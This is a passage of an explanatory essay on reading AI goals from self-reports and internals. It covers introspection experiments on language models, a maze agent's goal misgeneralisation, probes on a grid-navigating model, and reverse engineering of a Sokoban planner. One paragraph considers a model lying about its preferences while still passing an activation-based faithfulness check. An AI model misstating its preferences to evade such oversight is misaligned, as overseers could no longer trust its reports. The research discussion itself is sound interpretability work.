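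Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, though more capable, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour.

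The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. The model internally computes the answer it would give, then reports that answer's second letter. An outsider can't do that without running the model, so self-simulation is a form of privileged access, but it reveals only what the model would do, not why. A model that simulated Gregor's decision would find that he prefers machine A, but not that noise was the reason. To report his weights this way, it would have to simulate many decisions and fit weights to them before writing the first number.

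The models' reports of their weights pass a weaker version of the same test. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that nobody could infer Gregor's weights from the question alone, and they call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. But an outsider who can observe the model's choices can infer the weights from them, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

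*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The reports of weights would probably not meet it, because Atkinson and colleagues fitted a character's weights to 16 one-letter choices but averaged 24 reports of five numbers each. I think this standard is too strict for judging whether a report is grounded, since a report can depend on the right internal state even when an outsider could get the same answer with less computation. But it is a fair standard for deciding whether asking is worth the trouble.

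### A stored fact about Gregor

The main objection to calling these reports introspection is that the model may have retrieved a stored fact. Most chatbots can correctly say that they are language models because their developers trained them to, not because they inspected themselves. Fine-tuning on Gregor's choices might similarly have stored the fact that Gregor likes noise. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and say they didn't test whether the models introspect.

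*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes the general problem that an intervention on an internal state may change the model's report by a path that bypasses that state. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so it could make the model choose loud machines and, separately, make it say that Gregor likes them. The report would be true but not grounded in the preference it describes. It might also be wrong in new situations, because training can't store a fact about every situation the model will meet.

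The objection covers two different cases. In one, the model learns separately to choose loud machines and to describe Gregor as liking noise. Later training could then change the choices and leave the description out of date. In the other, the model stores a single fact, that Gregor likes noise, and uses it both to choose and to report. If that fact changed, the choices and the report would change together. Retrieving it may not count as introspection, but the report would be grounded and a good reading of the utility function.

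The results of Atkinson and colleagues are some evidence against the first case, at least for faithful models. If choosing and reporting were separate effects, we wouldn't particularly expect faithful models to use more of the same parts for both. The results can't distinguish a single stored fact from introspection, since we would expect shared parts either way.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out bypassing by changing a model's activations directly. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the activations of its Claude models as they read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for ordinary text to get a pattern that represents capitals. He told a model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

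In the best cases, the model immediately said that it had detected an injected thought and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the right layer and strength. A pattern for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of tampering, so it is hard to see how it could make the model report an injection except through the model's altered internal state. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and the setting unnatural.

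A reader of the essay by Morris and Plunkett suggested one such way. The injection may make the model more likely to mention the concept, and answering "yes" gives it an opportunity to do so. According to a reply, Lindsey then told the model to name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, so that "no" gave it the same opportunity, and got similar results. This weakens the suggested explanation but doesn't exclude subtler versions of it.

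Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in any trial without one. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%. But they often named the wrong concept, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and fill in the rest with a plausible guess, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. (Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found detection without false alarms, and trace it largely to the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.)

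Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections at all. In Lindsey's design, the trials with an injection are also the only unusual ones, so a model that reacts to anything unusual would get the same score. They therefore added trials without an injection, in which they filled the prompt with sentences saying that the model was obsessed with, for example, sushi. A model that detects injections specifically shouldn't report one in these trials.

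The models often reported an injection when they had only been given an obsessive prompt. Gemma-3-27B reported one in 48.5% of the trials with an obsessive prompt, 10.9% of those with a real injection and none of the ordinary trials. In another version of the test, the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation.

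These results don't apply directly to Claude, since only Anthropic can inject concepts into it. A model that confuses the two kinds of trial might also still be able to monitor itself. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it might correctly notice that it was preoccupied with sushi without knowing what caused the preoccupation.

They also re-examined a different kind of experiment, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on only the input, before the network had processed it, and the probes predicted the labels as well as the models did. When they scrambled the labels so that the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer. The models had probably worked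 out the labels from the text, as an outsider could.

In addition to success on such tests, Singh and colleagues want evidence of what they call second-order computation, in which one part of the network represents another part's state as a state of the model. For comparison, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would usually be right, and a change in the activations would cause the report, but nobody would say that the rule introspects. Second-order computation is a reasonable requirement for introspection in the ordinary sense. It matters less for reading a utility function, because a rule that printed Gregor's weights from whatever state drives his choices would give an observer what they want.

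### Preferences that belong to a character

The models in these experiments chose on behalf of Gregor, Macbeth and Thor, and the questions asked them to imagine being those characters. Even the preferences that nobody trained were a character's, since the model was guessing what Jean Valjean would like. An accurate report about Gregor therefore doesn't show that the model could report its own preferences, if it has any, just as a novelist can describe what a character wants without revealing what the novelist wants. Language models also show preferences when they choose without playing a part, but nobody has a list of hidden weights to check reports of those preferences against.

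The preferences were also unusually simple. In a linear utility function, going from 40 to 50 decibels matters as much as going from 70 to 80, and no attribute affects the importance of another. Many real preferences aren't linear. A shopper may not care about the width of a washing machine until it is too wide for the door, and no single weight can describe this. A model with such a preference couldn't have reported it here, because the question only allowed five numbers. The choices also involved no gambles, so the experiments don't show whether a model can report how much risk it would accept.

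Comparing the parts used for choosing and for reporting also has a practical limit, because a score of 0.2 means little by itself. Atkinson and colleagues could interpret their scores because they had built models they knew to be faithful or unfaithful. For a preference that arose during a model's ordinary training, someone would first need comparable models known to be faithful or unfaithful. Atkinson and colleagues also compared only small adapters, and training that changes the whole network might spread a preference more widely.

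Finally, the experiments gave the models no reason to misreport their preferences. Atkinson and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't depend on understanding the report, so it would work even if the report were in an unknown language. In principle, it could therefore be used on a model that misstates its preferences. But a model that lies about Gregor has to use his real weights to avoid stating them, so it might choose and report with the same parts and score as highly as an honest model.

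## Looking for the goal inside agents that cross mazes and grids

Researchers could ask a language model how much Gregor cares about noise, but a network that only steers a mouse through a maze can't answer questions. They have to infer its goal from its behaviour or look for it in its activations. Mazes suit this search because the goal is a place, so researchers can easily see whether the agent goes there. They have found activations that encode the target's location, and in one network they could often redirect the agent by changing a single activation. They have learned much less about how strongly these agents value reaching the target.

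### A mouse with two possible goals

In the best-known case, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top right corner earned much the same reward, so training didn't settle which the network would learn. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. AI researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

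Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It has 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a modern language model. It receives a picture of the maze and gives a probability to each of the four moves and to staying put.

They began with its behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was many steps from the fork, far from the fork in a straight line, or far from the top right corner.

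Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that the maze determines which one it pursues. A single utility function can also produce different choices in different mazes, just as someone who likes two cafés equally will go to whichever is closer. If the mouse traded the cheese off against the corner in this way, it should go for the cheese more often when the corner is far away. But the distance from the fork to the corner, on its own, predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese".

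The effect of straight-line distance is also hard to explain as a trade-off, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If two pieces of cheese are both 12 steps away, it shouldn't matter that one is just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese activates the goal of getting it. Their evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Of the 13 networks they checked from the same family, including this one, three showed no effect of that distance and one showed a slight opposite effect, whereas a longer walk to the cheese discouraged the mouse in all 13.

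One could still keep the single utility function by letting the value of the cheese depend on how close it looks, but this would be circular in the way Hayden and Niv criticized in the monkey experiments.

### Eleven maps of the cheese

The maze network turns its picture into a stack of grids called channels, each of which can show where some feature appears. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each with 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and found 11 channels in which the activations were high wherever the cheese was.

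To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were where it was in the other maze. Its behavior should therefore stay the same when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

They tried this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% is a stronger result than it looks, because the right first move is often the same for two different cheese locations.

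A second measure gave less clear results. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze had cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. More than two-thirds of the effect therefore remained without a change in the cheese's location. Replacing 11 other randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by 0.5% to 0.6%. The original 11 channels seem to carry the location of the cheese together with other information that the network uses.

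### Moving the target

Mini and colleagues then tried to redirect the mouse. They picked a square in the maze, found the matching position in one of the 11 channels (number 55), and set that one activation to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went towards the chosen square.

They measured success using the probability that the mouse takes each correct step on the direct path to the target. To allow for path length, they multiplied the n probabilities for a path of n steps and took the nth root. For a two-step path with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the result is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

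These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away only about 3% of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it might still get there by a longer route. The edits worked best for targets near the mouse's usual route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

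They also calculated a "cheese vector" by recording the network's activations with the cheese in the maze and subtracting the activations without it. Subtracting this vector while the mouse was choosing made it much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, the mouse then behaved just as it did when they hid the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse any keener on cheese. The vector therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular place rather than how much the mouse wants it.

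Later researchers have built on both the maze and the method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze to look for training methods that prevent goal misgeneralization. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the agents receive a goal and move towards places whose internal representation resembles the goal's. When the researchers gave a patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour through it. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent went round it. These edits made places attractive or unattractive, which is closer to changing an agent's preferences than moving imaginary cheese is.

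### A language model on a grid

Unlike a maze-solving network, which learns its goal from rewards, a language model can be told where to go. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it a grid written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out some reasoning and then chose one move at a time.

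The researchers calculated the best moves for each grid and counted how often the model made one of them. It did so 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. It never made a mistake on grids without inner walls, but only 67% of its moves were optimal on the most maze-like ones. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's errors therefore seem to come from the difficulty of the task and not from a bias toward, say, the top right corner.

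The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games.

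### What the probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues then looked for the grid and the goal in the model's activations. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and again just before it answered. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square was a wall, the goal, the model's own position or empty. Applying the probe to every square produced a map.

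A probe that only computed weighted sums got 39% of the squares right on 11 × 11 grids, while a small neural network got about 76% right. Some squares can be predicted from their coordinates alone, since the edge squares are walls, so the positions of the goal and the model are a better test. The probe's best guesses for these were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it located the walls less reliably.

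Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. A third estimated the number of steps to the goal, the closest thing here to value in the reinforcement-learning sense.

| What the researchers tried to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Steps to the goal | 3.2 steps off on average | 2.7 steps off on average |

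After reasoning, the map was less accurate but the next move was easier to predict. The model had apparently stopped keeping track of the whole grid and started preparing its answer. Longer plans were easier to recover before reasoning, although the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is a low bar, because the model often makes several moves in the same direction. (Researchers have found much clearer plans in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.)

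The map might also explain some of the model's mistakes, because a move that is wrong on the real grid can be right on the grid as the model represents it. On average, 58% of the wrong moves were optimal on the recovered map, which may mean that the model was pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs about where things were. However, the model's moves as a whole usually fitted the real grid better than the recovered map. Some wrong moves would also match the map by luck, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal.

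Interventions gave no evidence that the model acts on the information where the probes read it. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a grid with the goal or the model in a different position and inserted them into one layer at a time. This never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in all layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the text of the grid is much like showing the model another grid. The map may be spread over many layers, or the probes may have read a copy that the model doesn't use, like unit B in the toy network at the start.

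### Scoring a candidate utility function

Both studies compared behaviour with goals that the researchers already had in mind. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness, a general score for how well any candidate utility function predicts an agent's actions.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Taken literally, it predicts that the mouse will always go towards the cheese, which is wrong. The score therefore allows for incompetence by adding a number β:

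probability of going towards the cheese = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

With β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese more and more reliably. Of all the ways to behave that achieve a given average utility, this formula picks the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the utility function and its level of skill. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)

The next step is to find the β that predicts the mouse best. Here it is 0.69, which gives a probability of 80%. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for random guessing:

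0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. When an agent makes several decisions, its total score is the sum of its scores for each decision. If the agent's goal is unknown, a computer can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score.

A high score doesn't show that the agent represents the utility function. A mouse controlled by the rule "if the cheese is on the left, go left, and otherwise go right" would score 0.69, although nothing in it represents how good cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps us predict it.

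The function with the highest score may not be the one the agent was built to maximise. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. They rewarded it for reaching any of several goal squares and calculated the best way to behave. With the widest goal area, the true reward function scored 18.9, but a computer search found another function that scored 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better.

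The score also depends on where one observes the agent. In the training mazes, "get the cheese" and "go to the top right" would have predicted the cheese-seeking mouse's behaviour almost equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that reverse engineering might do better by identifying goals that still hold in new situations, but in 2024 they considered it less practical than studying behaviour. There are also proofs about how much behaviour can reveal in principle.

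### Where the target is and how much the agent wants it

A perfect reading of channel 55 would show which square the network represents the cheese as being on. It wouldn't show how far the mouse would walk for the cheese or whether it would give up the cheese to reach the corner, since two mice with identical maps could differ on both. The chosen juice cells in the monkeys had the same limitation, because they showed which juice the monkey took but not how much it was worth.

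A map of the target is closer to a belief than to a desire. If Arghal and colleagues had told the language model to stay as far from the goal square as possible, it would still have needed to represent where that square was, so the same probe might have recovered the same map.

Measuring how much an agent wants something requires making it choose between that thing and another. Suppose the mouse is equally likely to choose cheese eight steps away or the corner five steps away. If an activation encodes how much the mouse wants cheese, increasing it should make the two choices equally likely at a greater cheese distance, perhaps ten steps. It should not change which square the mouse goes to when it goes for the cheese. Changing the imagined location of the cheese changes that square but not the distance at which the choices are equally likely.

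The closest thing to this in the maze network is a "top-right vector". Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the mouse could get further into the top right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. The researchers suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner. But subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go there, as it should have if the vector encoded priority on a scale. The vector might only indicate that the way to the corner is open.

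*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a grid in which two routes lead to the same goal. The agent first learns only to reach the goal. The researchers then try to make it prefer one route by changing its activations. If the agent starts taking that route and still reaches the goal, they have changed a preference without damaging its ability to find its way.

Behaviour can give some information about strength, but the goal-directedness score is not designed to measure it. Multiplying every utility by 100 leaves the score unchanged, because a smaller β cancels the difference. Even multiplying by −1 leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. With only two outcomes, the only thing to learn is which one the agent prefers.

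With three outcomes, candidate utility functions can also differ in how far apart they place the outcomes. Suppose a mouse chooses freely between three exits and goes to the cheese 60% of the time, the corner 30% and an empty square 10%. A function that gives 1 to the cheese and 0 to everything else scores 0.15. Giving the corner 0.61 raises the score to 0.20, the highest any function can reach. But this method assumes that the percentages reflect how much the mouse wants each thing. A mouse that wanted only cheese, but failed to notice it in 40% of mazes and usually wandered to the corner instead, could produce the same percentages.

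Brown and Young (2026) measured preferences in this way on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, many of them with one object first and another later. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, with both objects in the maze, and scored every object with a method that chess organisations use to rate players. The difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one object over the other. It should choose the higher-scoring object 73% of the time if the difference is one point, and 88% if it is two.

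The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The training did not require this consistency, since the agents had only learned to seek one object at a time. But the test checks only the direction of each preference. A prediction would still count as correct if an agent chose the first object over the third 60% of the time instead of 88%, so the result is better evidence for the ranking of the objects than for the distances between their scores.

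Training history also affected what the agents valued. Those that had learned to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when these no longer helped them earn a reward. Brown and Young predicted much of this with a model that describes each agent by ten numbers, compared with the 4.8 million parameters in its network. The ten numbers are utilities fitted to the agents' choices. Brown and Young did not look for them inside the networks, so nobody yet knows whether the agents represent anything like them.

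## Reverse engineering a network that plays Sokoban

To find out whether Brown and Young's maze agents represent their fitted utilities, we might have to work out, step by step, how the networks choose. Researchers have made one of the most complete attempts at this on a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They found how it plans and which quantity it uses to choose between plans. That quantity ranks routes to a goal, but nobody has found a number in the network for the goal itself.

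### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box pushed onto the nearest target may block the others, so a good player has to think ahead. The levels in these experiments had four boxes, four targets and at most 8 × 8 squares of floor.

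Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It learns by reinforcement learning, with no built-in game rules or planning method. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a copy with 1.29 million parameters. Its rewards were +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every move. After two billion moves, it solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones.

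The network's behaviour suggested that it was planning. When the researchers made it wait six steps before its first move, the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose by 4.7 percentage points. It also walked in circles before touching a box, which gave it extra steps of computation. Most of these circles came at the start of a level, and the six-step wait eliminated about 75% of the early ones.

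### A direction for every square

Such behaviour could also come from good rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of another network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all, and another to predict the direction from which the player would next enter the square. Each probe used only that square's 32 activations in one layer, and did far better than a probe that used the picture of the board.

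The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples the researchers examined, some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the arrows shifted to another one.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels. In one set, the player could take a short route or a long one. In the other, a box could be pushed along either a short route or a long one. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

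Edits to the player's route succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of levels for the player's route and 4% to 32% for a box's route, perhaps because disrupting the short route leaves the long one as the obvious alternative. The probes' patterns still succeeded much more often, so the network seems to act on the plans that the probes detect.

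### One box on a small board

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network from the 2024 experiments builds its plans. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and it runs the layers three times per move. Each channel holds one number for every square, as in the maze network. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. They found 20 that represent future pushes of boxes and 10 that represent future moves of the player, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. Another 29 combine several directions, 8 mainly show where the targets are, and 8 pick out the next move. They couldn't label the other 21.

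A simplified example shows how these channels produce a plan. The floor has columns a to d and rows 1 to 4, counted from the top, and is surrounded by walls. The player is on a1, the only box is on b2 and the target is d4. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Either way, the player needs seven moves.

The network first marks possible pushes next to the things it recognises. The box produces marks for "down" and "right" on its own square. The target produces marks on the squares from which a push would reach it. The network then extends each mark by a square, forward from the box and backward from the target:

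| | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| First mark from the box | b2 down | b2 right |
| First mark from the target | c4 right | d3 down |
| Next mark from the box | b3 down | c2 right |
| Next mark from the target | b4 right | d2 down |

Each column now contains a complete route. The connections that extend a mark mostly extend it in a straight line, while weaker ones allow turns. Negative signals from walls and targets stop the marks from extending further. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these connections to a transition model, the part of a planning program that computes where an action leads.

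The box can't follow both routes, so the network has to choose. On every square, the channels for the different directions suppress one another. Suppose the mark on b2 has a strength of 0.52 for "down" and 0.50 for "right". The stronger mark weakens the other, which then offers less resistance, until only "down" is left. (The real network also breaks ties between these two directions in favour of "down".)

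Now suppose there is a wall on c4. The marks from the box run down to b4, turn right and reach the wall, which produces a negative number. The connections that extended the route carry this number back through b4 and b3 to b2. There it weakens "down", so "right" replaces it and the network abandons the bad plan.

Finally, the network turns the box's route into moves. On the board without the extra wall, the player must stand on b1 to push the box down. The player's channels copy the box's route, shifted to the squares behind the box, and add a route from a1 to b1. Other channels then pick out the mark under the player, which is "right", and the player moves right. After each move, the new picture of the board erases the mark that the player used.

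Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps separate channels for pushes in roughly the next ten steps and for later pushes, so it can store the plan for the second box until the first has passed.

### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels in 10,000 positions to try to change the player's move.

| What they edited | Success rate |
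|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move under the player | 98.9% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The test was lenient, because an edit succeeded if it could produce any one of the alternative moves. In 2024, when the researchers averaged over the alternatives, the box probe scored only 49.3%. The player channels scored low partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included positions where it was pushing one.

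The researchers also intervened to test how the network abandons plans. In 512 levels, they looked for moments when a mark lost more than half its strength just after the number in a neighbouring square had turned negative. They made that number positive and checked whether the mark survived. It did in 85% of cases in the channels for later pushes, but in only 49% in the channels for the next few pushes, where negative numbers also have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

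The researchers also tested whether the plans are stored only in the channels they had identified. Removing the information that the 59 channels representing routes carried over from earlier moves lowered the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

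The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where the marks faded before the routes were complete. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 kept the marks strong for longer. The network could then solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, whereas before it had failed above 15 × 15. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more copies that they trained separately, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

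Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They tried to predict every channel's activations with a simple formula based on the contents of the board and future moves. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the player channels. These figures probably understate what the researchers know, because the formula leaves out rejected plans. But the researchers can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

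### A value for routes

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of the marks to a value function. Evidence for or against a route spreads along it by changing the strength of its marks, and the stronger route survives. In 2024 they looked for a separate value for each competing plan and found none, but they used a probe trained on the network's forecast of its reward. The strength of the marks helps determine which plan the network chooses, as a value would, but it isn't a forecast of reward.

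In one experiment, researchers gave the network a head start on two routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and kept the longer one because that route's marks were stronger when they reached the target, even though the six extra pushes alone would lower the reward by 0.6. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network kept the short one.

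The network therefore takes the route that connects first or, if both connect at the same time, the one that connects more strongly. Marks spread one square at a time, so this is normally the shortest route. An observer would conclude that the network values short routes, but the marks contain no measure of a route's length, and the preference is a side effect of how the network searches.

The network chooses by the strength of the marks, but this strength isn't a represented utility, because it doesn't stand for how good outcomes are. The network uses it to compare routes that all end with a box on a target. On the small board, both routes earn 1 + 10 − 0.7 = 10.3, yet their marks have different strengths. The marks on a route into a wall get weaker because the box can't go there, whether or not it would be good to have it there. The network also doesn't use the marks to compare outcomes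 such as having three boxes on targets and having four.

The goal seems to lie in the connections that start a route backward from each target and stop routes when they reach a target. A copy trained to push boxes onto blue squares instead could extend, compare and abandon routes in exactly the same way, and only the connections that recognise targets would need to differ. A utility function that assigns 1 to a finished level and 0 to an unfinished one would predict the network's play quite well, but it would be a fitted utility that the observer has added to the description.

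Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own reasoning. They say they can point to both its planning process and its learned value function. The evidence for the planning process is strong. But "value function" here means whatever ranks the plans, and you could understand the ranking completely without knowing what the plans are for.

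### The number that looks most like utility

The network does compute a number in units of reward. It has two outputs, one that chooses the next move and one that forecasts the total reward still to come. Training uses the forecast to judge whether moves turned out better than expected.

If the forecasts were perfect, an observer could work out the reward for each move from them:

reward for a move = forecast before it − 0.97 × forecast after it

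The 0.97 is the discount the researchers used in training. Suppose the only remaining box needs two more pushes. The last push earns −0.1 + 1 + 10 = 10.9, so the forecast just before it is 10.9. One push earlier, the forecast is −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.9 = 10.473. Subtracting 0.97 × 10.9 from 10.473 gives −0.1, the cost of a move. Someone who had never seen the reward rules could recover them this way.

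However, the trained network doesn't use the forecast to choose. If someone deleted that output, the network would make exactly the same moves, so the forecast resembles unit B in the toy network. It also seems to be calculated from the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain 95% to 99.5% of its variation from each channel's average over the board. They think the averages indirectly count the squares the player will step on. The number that looks most like a utility therefore records what the designers rewarded, and the moves don't depend on it. (*Represented but Not Used*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, takes its title from the same kind of gap between value and choice.)

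### What a stranger to the game could recover

The researchers already knew the rules of Sokoban, which helped them recognise what the channels represented. Someone who had only the network and recordings of its games would find this harder, but could probably still find the plans. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels of the four extra copies with an automatic method that checks how well each channel predicts later movements. Using it requires knowing which coloured squares move, but not what the game is about. On the original network's box and player channels, the method's F1 score, which penalises both missed channels and false alarms, was 73.7%.

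The stranger could then see that routes start at brown squares (the boxes), end at red ones (the targets) and are blocked by black ones (the walls). They would naturally conclude that the network tries to move brown things onto red squares. Watching a few games would suggest the same conclusion with much less work.

Examining the connections would be more useful when the games are ambiguous, as they were for the mouse whose cheese was always near the top right corner. If every Sokoban target in training had been in that corner, the recordings wouldn't show whether the network was aiming for red squares or for the corner. The stranger might be able to tell from the connections, by checking whether backward routes start wherever there is a red square.

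The stranger could not recover how much the network values one placed box relative to a finished level, because no part that the researchers have explained compares the two. Changing the network's goal would be difficult for the same reason. There is no number to adjust, so one would have to alter the connections that recognise targets.

### The cost of understanding larger networks

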